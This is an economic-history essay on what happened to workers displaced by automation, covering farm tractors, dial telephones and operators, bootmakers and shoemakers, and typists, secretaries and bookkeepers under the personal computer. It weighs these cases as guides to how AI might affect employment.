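Farm employment could also have fallen through retirement. A farmhand who was 20 in 1910 was 70 in 1960, so employment could have halved without anyone losing a job if enough young people had chosen other work. Spread evenly over fifty years, the decline comes to about 1.3 percent a year, which is slower than workers retire from an occupation with forty-year careers. But most of the fall in the farm population came after 1940, when it was much faster. Children's choices must have accounted for a good part of the decline. Haws, Just and Price, who studied how farms pass between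 generations, found that fewer than one in five farm families had a child who took over. The figure doesn't show how many of the other children wanted to leave and how many saw no future in staying.

### What happened to the people machines displaced

The best evidence on individual workers comes from two doctoral dissertations that follow men from one census to another. In *Essays in Labor Economics*, French (2022) started with men who worked in farming in 1910 and looked for them in the 1920 and 1940 censuses. Counties that bought a lot of machinery may have differed from others in other ways, so French used the roughness of the farmland to isolate the effect of the machines. Rough ground made large equipment harder to use. Roughness had no measurable relation to farm productivity in 1900, before tractors, but was associated with lower productivity by 1920.

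Machinery affected hired hands and farmers differently. In counties with equipment investment one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between counties), hired hands were about 10 percentage points more likely to have left farming by 1920. The effect on farmers and their family members was about a quarter as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the value of their labor rose.

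The displaced farm workers mostly stayed in the same county and were as likely as anyone else to have a job in 1920. Men who left farm work usually moved to a better-paid occupation, but by 1940 those who had left highly mechanized counties earned roughly a third less than those who had left other counties. This estimate is uncertain because the sample is small, and a gap that large would appear about 9 percent of the time even if machinery had no effect. The men displaced by machines may also have been less able to begin with, although they were just as likely to be able to read.

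The next generation followed the same pattern. In 1940, farmers' sons from the mechanized counties who took jobs outside farming earned about 16 percent more than similar men from other counties. But the sons of men who had left farming in those counties earned less than their peers.

French calculates that machinery caused at most 9 percent of the moves out of farming between 1910 and 1920. This supports the view that most people left for something better, but it is weak evidence about the later decades, because fewer than 4 percent of farms had a tractor in 1920.

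*Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy* (Eisner, 2021) follows Midwestern men from 1910 to 1930 and 1940. Early tractors worked better on wheat, oats and hay than on corn, so Eisner used the crops each county grew in 1910 to predict where tractors would spread, then compared farm people with their neighbors in the same county. Men already working on farms in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930 if tractors had come to their county, and more likely to have left the labor force. The effect was smaller by 1940. Contrary to the usual story, boys growing up on farms in 1910 were more likely to become farm workers where tractors spread.

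Eisner concludes that adults struggled to learn the new work and the young adapted to it. That may be right, but a man who was 45 in 1910 was 65 in 1930, and if tractors made his farm more profitable, he might have stopped working because he could afford to. Her figures for 1940 also show that the boys had less schooling, lower wages and more non-wage income, as one would expect of farmers, so it is unclear whether they were better off. Eisner (2019), an earlier version, estimated that for every farm resident exposed to tractors, 0.4 had moved off the farm by 1930 while manufacturing gained only 0.2 jobs. Nearby factories therefore did not absorb everyone who left, although some may have found work in services or other counties.

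Both studies leave out women, Eisner leaves out the South, and French's linked records underrepresent Black and illiterate workers, so they provide little evidence about the people who probably had the hardest time. Mechanical cotton pickers spread after the Second World War, and White links them to large-scale migration out of the Deep South. Across two great migrations, about 3 million Black Americans moved to northern and western cities. A history of farm mechanization that relies on white Midwestern men is likely to understate how hard the transition was.

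*Refugees from Dust and Shrinking Land* (Long and Siu, 2018) examines migration from the Dust Bowl, the region of the southern plains that drought and erosion ruined in the 1930s. It found that farmers were less likely to move away than people in other occupations, and that those who did move gained from it. Their trouble came mainly from the weather, so the study shows how well farmers could start again but doesn't measure the effect of tractors.

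The country as a whole gained a great deal from the tractor. White estimates that the United States would have been almost 10 percent poorer in 1955 without it, and he and Steckel later estimated the gain at about 8 percent. In French's model, the new machinery left 84 percent of people better off over their lifetimes and 16 percent worse off. The losses came to 11 percent of the total gains, so the winners could easily have compensated the losers.

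### How people differ from horses

Most farm workers found other jobs after the tractor because people can do far more kinds of work than horses can. That versatility protects workers only while there is still some work that machines can't do. Horses had similar protection in the nineteenth century, when railways replaced them on long journeys but created demand for short trips to the station. Transformative AI would, by definition, take over most of the work that machines can't yet do. A displaced worker might then be in the position of a farmhand in 1932, when factories weren't hiring.

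Some work would survive because customers want a person to do it, and something similar happened to horses. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, about a fifth as many as the horses and mules on farms in 1918. Owners kept nearly all of them for recreation, but few of the animals earn enough to cover their upkeep. People may care much more about having a human teacher, nurse or musician than about seeing a horse, and such jobs could pay well if the buyers are rich, but we can't estimate from the history of horses how many of these jobs there would be.

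AI could also make nearly everything people buy cheaper, so a low wage would buy more, whereas the tractor cut only part of the cost of keeping a horse. Whether that wage would be enough to live on depends on whether the value of human work falls faster than the cost of living, a question for formal models of wages under full automation. Land could remain expensive even if manufactured goods became almost free.

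Farmers could respond to the tractor by breeding fewer horses. Federally inspected plants slaughtered only 6 percent of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, which suggests that the population shrank largely because old animals died and farmers did not replace them. People would be worse off because the number looking for work does not adjust to employers' needs in that way. A drop in demand for labor would therefore push wages down further.

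Ownership would still matter if machines could do every task. Unlike horses, people can own land, companies and the machines themselves, and live on the income. French's results show how much this can matter even when automation is partial, since the farmers gained from the same equipment that pushed out their hired hands. People who have only their wages to live on would not benefit unless someone shared the income from ownership with them.

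Unlike horses, voters can demand that governments give them a share of the income machines produce. In the 1930s the US government responded to distress on farms by paying farmers to grow less, but research that Boone and Wilse-Samson cite found that places receiving more of this money lost residents on balance. Workers whom machines had fully replaced could still vote, but they would have to win their share of the income without the threat of a strike, which works only when employers need their labor.

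## Telephone operators and bootmakers, whose later lives were traced

Researchers who follow people from one census to the next usually leave out women, as French and Eisner did with farm families, because most women changed surnames when they married. Despite this obstacle, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced American telephone operators, whose work machines took over one city at a time. The economic historian Hillary Vipond, of Schneider and Vipond, has traced English bootmakers in a similar way. The effects on the two groups were almost opposite. Dial telephones hurt women who already worked as operators but did little measurable harm to those who came of age later, whereas established bootmakers mostly kept their trade and young men stopped entering it.

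### Operators and the dial

Early telephones had no dials. A caller told an operator whom he wanted to reach, and she connected the two lines by plugging a cord into a switchboard, which was known as call switching. In 1920 operators made up about 2 percent of all working women in the United States and 4 percent of young, white, American-born ones. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone network through regional subsidiaries, employed more women than any other company. It hired no Black operators until after 1940. The job paid better than factory work but was tiring, and up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Because turnover was so high, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

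Mechanical switching let callers make their own connections by turning a dial. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the cutover to dial service took a few minutes. Companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies. Dial service reached 32 percent of the telephones in AT&T's system by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940.

| Year | Operators in telephone companies | Of these, white American-born women aged 16 to 25 | Share married | Operators in other industries |
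|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 52,000 | 8% | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 92,000 | 12% | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 108,000 | 23% | 22,800 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 42,000 | 40% | 41,200 |

The number of young women working as operators for telephone companies dropped by 61 percent in the 1930s. The companies kept experienced operators for the harder calls and hired far fewer beginners. The national headcount doesn't show this change. The total number of operators fell by only 5 percent in that decade, and it rose by 38 percent between 1920 and 1940, while AT&T was installing dials across the country. Those totals alone would support the same story about operators that people tell about bank tellers.

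### How the operators were traced

Feigenbaum and Gross dated the cutovers to dial from AT&T's records and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. They focused on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people, because these usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. After a cutover, the number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent compared with cities that still had manual service.

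Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the comparison adjusts for population. Some of the remaining differences in timing look nearly arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. A more serious worry is that AT&T may have automated first where workers were scarce, which would have made it easier for displaced operators to find other work. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that employment had been growing faster in those cities before the switch, and their results did not change when they adjusted for expected local growth.

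The study used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their relatives' pages, to find women after they married. This yielded 27,473 operators who could be observed in two censuses ten years apart, either 1920 and 1930 or 1930 and 1940. The study matched most of them with working women in the same neighborhood who were close in age and alike in race, marital status and whether they had children. It then compared the gap between operators and neighbors in cities that had a cutover with the same gap in cities that did not.

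Feigenbaum and Gross found only about 17 percent of the operators they looked for. They weighted the sample to resemble the whole group, but weighting can't correct for differences that the census did not record. Women without descendants to research them are probably still underrepresented. The chance of finding a woman did not depend on whether her city had a cutover, which makes a serious bias in the comparison less likely.

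### The operators ten years later

The table gives the estimated effect of a cutover, in percentage points, by the woman's age at the first census. These figures come from the strictest version of the analysis, which compares each operator only with her own matched neighbors.

| Ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | −8 | −5 | −8 | −12 |
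| Still working at all | −4 | −3 (uncertain) | −3 (uncertain) | −8 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | +10 | +6 (uncertain) | +19 | +6 (uncertain) |

Even without a cutover, only about a quarter of operators were still in the job ten years later. Cutovers ended roughly a third of the careers that would have lasted that long. Women over 25 suffered most. About 40 percent of them would have stayed, and more than half of those who lost their place as operators were no longer working at all. Some may have married instead, though the evidence is weak.

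Few of the displaced women moved to another job in the telephone industry. Hotels, hospitals and other businesses added about 35,000 switchboard jobs between 1920 and 1940, but a cutover barely changed an operator's chance of ending up in one. A forecast that displaced operators would move into those jobs would have been wrong, even though the work was nearly the same.

The effect on pay is harder to judge. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross ranked occupations by what women in them typically earned that year. They write that the scores of operators who experienced a cutover fell by 5 percent while those of other operators rose by 8 percent, which suggests a gap of 13 percent. Their regression results imply a smaller gap. Operators in cities without a cutover ended up in occupations that paid about 8 percent more than their neighbors' occupations, and a cutover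 reduced that advantage by 5 or 6 points. The measure also doesn't capture pay cuts for women who took a worse-paid job in the same occupation.

Two censuses ten years apart can't show how long a woman spent out of work in between. A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, followed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a year. By the end of the year, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs in other industries, which leaves 27 with neither. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

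### The young women who came after

Younger women did much better. A cutover reduced the share of white American-born women aged 16 to 25 who were telephone operators by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job was effectively unchanged (up 0.03 points). These women also did not marry earlier or stay in school longer.

This is the study's most reassuring result, but it is less certain than its summary suggests. The employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, which is just wide enough to include a fall of 0.66 points, the drop that would occur if every lost operator job left one more young woman without work. No effect is still the best guess, and the same analysis also found none for larger cities or for women aged 26 to 35.

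Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, and the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often moved into office jobs that paid about as much as operator work, while teenagers were more likely to wait tables. On average, the 16- to 20-year-olds worked in occupations that paid about 2 percent less.

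Cheaper telephone service did not create these jobs, so the Jevons argument doesn't apply. Telephone companies usually raised their rates after switching to dialing, which saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone per year. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that the newcomers pushed other groups out of restaurant or office work. They found no sign that wages fell either, although they could not exclude a change of 10 percent in either direction. They think employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the added secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed such workers before, such as a doctor's office hiring a stenographer to take notes.

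That explanation fits the evidence, but the case for it rests partly on ruling out the others. It also has limits as a basis for forecasts. Cutovers did reduce young women's employment in cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, and cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly hired men, also adjusted less well. The women were white and American-born, office work was growing fast, and employers shut other women out of many of the same jobs. The dial eliminated about 2 percent of young women's jobs in a city, while a machine that could also do office and restaurant work might eliminate many of the rest.

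### Why AT&T took until 1978

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical switching in 1889, supposedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was redirecting calls meant for him. AT&T did not put its first dial telephones into service until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia, and replaced its last local operators in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used the company's archives to explain why the switch to dial took nearly ninety years.

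Early automatic switching equipment was no cheaper or better than a good operator. Switching was also tied to almost everything else AT&T did. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. They couldn't enter the name on a dial that had only numerals, so AT&T added letters that let them spell the start of it. Converting an exchange also required new telephones and directories, sometimes a new building, and customers willing to dial their own calls.

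Feigenbaum and Gross model this by treating switching as part of every activity in the company. Automating a task saves money, but the company loses money when switching and the activities around it use mismatched technology. Suppose an activity costs 80 cents by hand. Automating both switching and the task that goes with it saves 15 cents on each, which lowers the cost to 50 cents. Automating switching alone saves 15 cents but loses 20 cents to the mismatch, which raises the cost to 85 cents. In this example, no company would automate switching alone, even if the machine were free. It would have to change everything together, which pays only if the savings cover the much larger investment.

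After 1919, the main obstacle to automation was the small size of many local markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers can form more than a billion pairs. Large cities therefore needed ever more operators, and AT&T worried that it would eventually have to hire most of the young women there. Small towns didn't have this problem, so automation saved little in them until the equipment improved or the town grew. The Depression and the Second World War caused further delays.

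This history supports economists who expect AI to spread slowly through large organizations, since many office tasks are as closely tied to other work as switching was. It is less reassuring for workers, because the slow national pace gave an operator more years in the job only if her city converted late. AT&T took almost six decades to convert the whole country, but an operator in Lawrence lost her switchboard in one night.

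### English bootmakers

Bootmaking employed nearly a quarter of a million people in England in the mid-nineteenth century. Craftsmen cut the leather, stitched the upper part of the boot and attached the sole. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather. Workers with the new machines could produce more than four times as much as those using the old methods, according to Platypus Economics, an economics newsletter. Faster stitching put pressure on manufacturers to speed up the other steps. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers went on strike for more than a year to stop the change.

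The newsletter puts the number of bootmakers at about 220,000 in 1851 and 213,000 in 1911. It presents this as a case of the Jevons paradox, with cheaper boots leading people to buy more of them. Lower prices probably helped keep the number steady, but England's population also roughly doubled over those sixty years, which would have increased demand for boots at any price. Bootmaking's share of the workforce fell by about half.

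In *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond (2024) found much more change than the steady total shows. Researchers normally sort British census answers into about 800 occupations, but people's own descriptions of their work distinguish about 15,000 (Vipond 2022, *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*). She used machine learning to sort these descriptions by task, which let her separate the old crafts from factory jobs such as machinist and riveter. Between 1851 and 1911, about two thirds of the craft jobs (152,000) disappeared, and 144,000 new jobs appeared.

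The new jobs were often in different places from the old ones. According to Vipond's thesis, craft jobs declined in every English county, while the new jobs were mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. Platypus Economics puts nearly half of the new jobs in those two counties, a weaker claim but still a high concentration. The national headcount therefore doesn't show whether a young man in Cornwall could still find work making boots there.

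Vipond then linked individuals from one census to the next and found that established bootmakers, particularly men, rarely lost their place in the trade. The crafts shrank because young men stopped joining them. She attributes the older men's security to slow adoption, which left enough demand for handmade boots to keep them busy. Layoff statistics would have given little warning of the decline, and they might give little today if companies respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported of some American firms.

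This evidence on incumbents is much better than a headcount, but it doesn't show that they prospered. The British census did not record pay, so a bootmaker who kept working for half his former earnings would look the same as one who did well. Handloom weavers also stayed in their trade for decades, and doing so ruined many of them.

It is also unclear how much the young men lost. Vipond writes in her thesis that they increasingly chose not to enter the trade, but the abstract of her newer paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), describes opportunities vanishing for them. A youth who turned down bootmaking for a better job as a railway clerk would have gained from the change, while one who couldn't find a master to train him would have lost. It is hard to tell how many gained and how many lost, because a census can't identify the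 men who would otherwise have become bootmakers.

### American shoemakers

Shoemakers in the United States fared worse. Cockriel (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*, studied the McKay stitcher, a machine for sewing on soles that came into use in 1861. It let a less skilled worker do that job 60 times faster than a traditional shoemaker. The patent owner licensed it in only a few places, so in 1870 there were about 700 machines in just 15 counties. Shoemakers elsewhere faced more competition if shoes from those counties were cheap to ship to them. Cockriel compared shoemakers with other workers in counties more and less exposed to this competition.

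Within ten years, shoemakers in the most exposed tenth of counties were 23 percentage points more likely to have left the craft than those in the least exposed tenth. They tended to move into less skilled work. Among those who reported more than $100 of property, its value was 16 percent lower, a difference equal to 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages. Their children also went into lower-paid occupations, and the effect was still visible in 1900. The new factory jobs went largely to people from poorer and less literate families.

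These results are hard to reconcile with Vipond's. The difference may be partly because Americans changed occupations more often. Cockriel's figures imply that about 44 percent of shoemakers left the craft within ten years even in the least exposed counties, so many may have been less attached to it than English craftsmen were. Machines may also have taken over the market faster in the United States. Neither study compares the two countries directly, so neither can confirm these explanations. But the contrast makes it risky to cite the English bootmakers as evidence that incumbents are usually safe.

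Age seems to have mattered in other American industries too. Hobijn and Kaplan (2024) linked census records from the late nineteenth century and found that older workers were more likely to switch to unskilled physical labor, while younger ones led the move into growing occupations. Vipond told Platypus Economics that the English transition was slow enough for older workers to stay in the trade, and that this would be much harder if AI moves faster. The operators' experience suggests measuring that speed within a workplace or a town, because national adoption rates are a poor guide to how soon a 45-year-old's employer will change over or what other work she could do nearby.

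## Typists, secretaries and bookkeepers after the personal computer

Many of the young women who would once have become telephone operators went into typing and secretarial work instead, and in the 1980s the personal computer began to change that work too. This case is closer to AI than most of the older ones because it involves office workers who handled documents and figures. Forecasters draw opposite lessons from it. Typists nearly disappeared, but according to a popular story about the spreadsheet, the United States lost 400,000 bookkeeping jobs and gained 600,000 accounting jobs.

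### From the typewriter to the word processor

Clerks copied letters and accounts by hand until offices adopted the typewriter in the late nineteenth century. It was faster than a pen, but every machine needed an operator, so a labor-saving machine created a new job, that of typist. According to *The Past, Present, and Future of Office Work*, an essay in the Forked Lightning newsletter, typewriters made accurate written records cheap for the first time, and businesses started recording far more of their meetings, phone calls and sales.

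Office and administrative support grew from less than 12 percent of US employment in 1950 to about 17 percent in 1980, according to *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. By 2019 the share had fallen back to its 1950s level, a decline the summary attributes to the mass adoption of personal computers.

Office support workers fell from 17 percent of employed Americans in 1980 to 11 percent of a much larger total in 2024, but their number probably didn't fall. Seventeen percent of the roughly 99 million Americans employed in 1980 is about 17 million people, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 19.3 million office support jobs in 2024. The categories have changed since 1980, so the increase is uncertain, but quoting only the share gives the impression of a collapse.

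### How many typists and secretaries are left

Losses were much heavier in some office jobs than in others. The table compares figures from the government's 1983 household survey, when the numbers of typists and secretaries were both near their peak, with the Bureau's recent counts and projections.

| Occupation | 1983 | Latest count | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processor operators | 0.9 million | 40,400 (2025) | 26,500 (2035) |
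| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3.9 million | 3.45 million (2024) | 3.44 million (2034) |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 2.0 million | 1.53 million (2025) | 1.45 million (2035) |

The number of typists has fallen by about 95 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* lists word processors and typists first, with a projected further decline of 34 percent by 2035. The number of secretaries has fallen by only about 11 percent, while total employment has grown by more than half since 1983.

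These comparisons are rough. The household survey counts people, while the Bureau's recent figures count jobs and so include someone with two jobs twice. The survey also adopted new occupational categories in 1983 and 2003, which makes it risky to combine figures from before and after either date. Job titles changed too, so a typist whose employer renamed her an administrative assistant was counted in a different occupation even if her work stayed the same. The Bureau also counts medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into written reports, separately from typists. There are now 43,900 of them, which is more than the number of typists.

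*How the Internet Rewired Work* (Sigelman, 2025) states that secretarial jobs fell by nearly 60 percent between 1970 and 1980, and uses this history to argue that AI will reshuffle work in stages. If about 3.9 million secretaries remained after such a fall, there would have been nearly 10 million in 1970, or one in eight American workers. All office support jobs together made up perhaps one in seven, and secretaries can't have held nearly all of them. Office support was also still growing in the 1970s. A change in job categories may explain the reported fall.

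There would be fewer secretaries today without health care. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* reports that medical secretaries hold 850,000 of the 3.45 million jobs and are the only group expected to grow. An aging population has increased demand for them, as it has for radiologists.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for secretaries have tended to underestimate job losses. CareerPlanner's *Job Outlook for: Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, a copy of an older edition of the projections, gives 3.99 million jobs in 2016 and a projected loss of 192,000 by 2026. By 2024 the loss had reached 537,000, though the pandemic and revised categories may account for part of it. The Bureau then projected that general secretaries, the largest group, would lose 30,800 jobs between 2024 and 2034. Its count for 2025 was 54,200 lower than in 2024,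 and its *Occupations with the largest job declines* now shows a loss of 114,100 by 2035.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will change the economy at its historical pace, and it acknowledges that its methods are not designed for rapid change. Its projections are therefore not independent evidence that AI will affect office jobs slowly.

### Managers who type for themselves

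The personal computer made typing easy enough for managers and professionals to do it themselves, since they could correct a mistake on the screen without retyping the page. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives this as a reason the number of secretaries continues to fall. Staff prepare their own documents, and many managers now do tasks they once gave to an assistant.

A reader of the economist Brad DeLong's newsletter described how this happened in one engineering office. The engineers wrote their reports in longhand, and typists produced the final version. The reader persuaded the engineers that they could type faster with two fingers than they could write, and gave each of them a typewriter. Next the typists got word processors, and then everyone got a personal computer. The office no longer needed typists, so the reader made them research assistants. This was a good outcome, but it depended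 on a manager who wanted more research done and thought the typists could do it.

Having engineers type their own reports can save time and still cost more. Suppose an engineer spends 60 minutes writing a report by hand and a typist spends 20 minutes typing it. If the engineer can type it herself in 60 minutes, the company saves the typist's 20 minutes. If it takes her 75 minutes, the total time still falls from 80 minutes to 75. But if she earns three times as much as the typist, the cost rises from 200 (3 × 60 + 20) to 225 (3 × 75), in units of the typist's pay per minute. A company could easily miss this increase, because the typist's salary comes off the budget and nobody records the engineer's extra time.

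Measures of which jobs a machine threatens can miss this kind of displacement. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced categories that compare occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. A similar exercise in 1975 might have rated typists as safe because a computer could not turn a manager's handwriting into a clean letter. It would have missed the possibility that managers would no longer need someone else to produce the letter. Bank tellers lost work in a similar way when customers began banking on their phones.

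Secretaries lasted longer than typists because they also kept calendars, dealt with visitors and knew whom to call, and a word processor did not make that work much easier for a manager. But a manager with fewer documents to hand over needed less of a secretary's time, so companies could have one assistant support several managers.

### The office of the future

In a 1975 Business Week feature on the "office of the future", George Pake, who ran Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, predicted that by 1995 he would have a screen and keyboard on his desk and use them to call up documents. He was right, and an executive with his own keyboard needs a typist much less.

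In the 1970s, IBM and many other equipment makers expected typing to become more specialized. They promoted central word processing departments, in which trained operators would type for the whole company. This was a reasonable plan while word processing machines were expensive, but it made little sense once every employee could have one.

Wassily Leontief, who compared workers with horses, made a more precise forecast with Faye Duchin in the mid-1980s. In their fast-adoption scenario, clerical workers fell from about 18 percent of US employment in 1978 to about 11 percent in 2000. By the National Bureau's figures, office support was still around 12 percent in 2019. Leontief and Duchin were roughly right about how far the share would fall but about two decades too early, which was enough time for a clerk aged 45 in 1985 to reach retirement age.

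### What office software did to jobs and pay

The best causal evidence on office computers comes from *Computerization of White Collar Jobs* (Dillender and Forsythe, 2022), which uses online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2016. When a company started asking for new software in a particular office job, it usually asked for more skills as well, and it added tasks that had belonged to higher-level office work.

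Dillender and Forsythe then compared local labor markets to estimate how software adoption affected employment and pay. Companies in a booming area may buy more software and also hire more people, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore predicted each area's software adoption from national figures, which a local boom barely affects.

Employment in office support was about 1 percentage point lower where the use of office software was one standard deviation higher. If that is a point of an area's total employment, it equals about one office support job in twelve. College graduates in office support earned over 3 percent more. Total employment rose, mainly among college-educated women, but there were also negative effects on wages elsewhere, for workers with and without degrees.

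The National Bureau's summary describes these results as a modest positive effect on wages and employment in local labor markets. That is fair for total employment, but readers could conclude that office software created clerical jobs, when it reduced them. Forsythe told the Illinois News Bureau that the growth came from the white-collar jobs that office support workers assist. A clerk without a degree would have gained little from it.

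The study begins in 2007, when most typist jobs had already disappeared, so it can't measure how the first personal computers affected typists. It also relies on job advertisements, which may differ from the work staff actually did. Its use of national figures to predict local software adoption works only if the areas expected to adopt more software would otherwise have recovered from the 2008 recession similarly to other areas.

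Forsythe also expected the remaining office workers to be safer from future automation because their jobs had become broader and less routine. That was sensible when each program did one kind of task, but breadth is weaker protection against an AI system that can draft a letter, arrange a meeting and check an invoice.

### Where the spreadsheet figures come from

VisiCalc, the first electronic spreadsheet, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. Before then, accountants filled in large paper grids by hand, and changing one number could mean hours of recalculation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) retold the story in May to suggest that AI may not force human labor to move far. VisiCalc did in minutes what had taken teams of accountants days, and some people predicted mass unemployment among bookkeepers. Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* (2026)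 summarizes a February column in which Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal also used the example. He wrote that as spreadsheets arrived in the early 1980s, the number of bookkeepers fell, but the number of accountants and financial analysts rose even more.

The usual figures come from the NPR podcast Planet Money, which covered spreadsheets in *Episode 606* (2015). The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* credits the podcast with finding 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. Naughton's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?* quotes a passage that gives the same numbers for the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch. Goldstein (2015), the podcast's co-host, said in a related radio report that spreadsheets had made it so easy to ask "what if" that people now do it all day.

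The figure for clerks is about right. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson 2025) estimates from census data that the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, a loss of 510,000 over a slightly longer period. But the size of the loss depends heavily on the source. The household survey counted about 2 million of these clerks in 1983. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 1.53 million jobs in 2025, and comparing that with the census figure for 1980 would give a loss of only 90,000. FRED's *Employed full time* series was already down to 1.11 million in 2000 because it leaves out part-time and self-employed bookkeepers.

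The gain of 600,000 accountants is plausible, but it is only slightly more than they would have gained by keeping pace with total employment. The household survey counted about 1.1 million accountants and auditors in 1983, and total US employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015. Growth at that rate would have added about 550,000 accountants. Clerks and accountants together gained 200,000 jobs on a base of roughly 2.7 million, or about 7 percent. Like bank tellers before 2010, they grew in number, but much more slowly than total employment.

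### Whether the spreadsheet was responsible

The spreadsheet does not explain the loss of bookkeeping jobs well. Bookkeepers mainly record transactions, post them to the right account and check that the books balance, which is work that accounting and payroll programs do. Spreadsheets are better suited to budgets and forecasts, which accountants and managers prepared. According to the Journal of Accountancy, certified accountants were able to throw away their own columnar pads only after Lotus 1-2-3 came out for IBM-compatible computers, a few years after VisiCalc.

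In a 1984 article, *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (available from Pocket), the journalist Steven Levy described early spreadsheet enthusiasts who were executives, wholesalers, retailers and small-business owners. Americans were about to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs that year. Like managers who typed their own letters, these users were doing work they might otherwise have given to someone else.

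The timing also doesn't fit well with Ip's account, in which the number of bookkeepers fell as the software arrived. The household survey shows about 2 million bookkeeping clerks in both 1983 and 1987, so their number held steady while spreadsheets were spreading fastest. The later decline could still be a delayed effect, since companies take time to reorganize.

Accounting had also been changing for decades before 1979. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen hired Joseph Glickauf in 1946 to investigate electronic computers (Klaas 2025). Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, lists calculating machines, punch cards, mainframes and databases among the technologies that automated accounting over a century in which the number of accountants kept rising. He argues from this that it is mostly impossible to forecast which jobs AI will affect. His history also makes it hard to credit the spreadsheet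 with the growth in accountants after 1980, because their number was already rising before it.

The Jevons argument may still explain part of the growth. Cheaper calculation let companies ask for analysis that nobody would have paid for in 1975, though most of that new work may have gone to other occupations. By one compilation of Bureau figures, the number of accountants and auditors grew by only about 15 percent between 1987 and 2000, while the number of financial managers and analysts grew from 600,000 to 1.5 million. Financial deregulation and a stock market boom in those years would have created jobs for analysts even without computers.

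The number of accountants has since fallen, which a history of the spreadsheet ending in 2015 would miss. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites an analysis that found 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. The loss is more than half of the gain in the Planet Money story. Employers complain of a shortage, so the decline doesn't look like simple displacement. Students have also been avoiding the profession. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter report that accounting majors fell from 22 percent of business graduates in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021. In the last decade of that period, accounting majors' median pay went from about $5,000 below that of finance majors to $17,000 below.

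### Whether bookkeepers became accountants

Most bookkeepers probably didn't get the new accounting jobs, so the story isn't reassuring for them. Accountants typically need a bachelor's degree, while some employers hire bookkeeping clerks with only a high school diploma. Median pay in 2025 was $83,680 for accountants and $50,670 for the clerks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that some clerks may become accountants or auditors with experience and more education.

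In 1983 about nine in ten bookkeeping clerks were women, compared with fewer than four in ten accountants. Women entered accounting in large numbers over the following decades, but many of them were probably young graduates who had never worked as bookkeepers. Researchers would need to follow individual clerks, as Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators, to find out how many became accountants.

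The loss of 510,000 positions over 38 years averages about 1 percent a year, so employers, like banks with their tellers, could have made most of the cuts by not replacing people who left. In that case, the harm fell partly on young women without degrees, who had one fewer route into a steady office job.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Autor and Thompson estimate that the average real pay of bookkeeping clerks rose by 39 percent, from $13.07 an hour in 1980 to $18.17 in 2018, while their number fell by 32 percent. Stock and inventory clerks also lost many routine tasks to computers, but their pay fell by 13 percent, from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose by 175 percent.

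Autor and Thompson explain the difference by which tasks were left. Computers took over the easier part of a bookkeeping clerk's job, such as copying and adding figures. The clerk still had to work out why two accounts disagreed, which takes training, so someone who could only copy figures no longer qualified. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder part, such as calculating prices and tracking stock. The clerk still had to count boxes and shelve them, which almost anyone can do, so more people could take the job, and pay fell.

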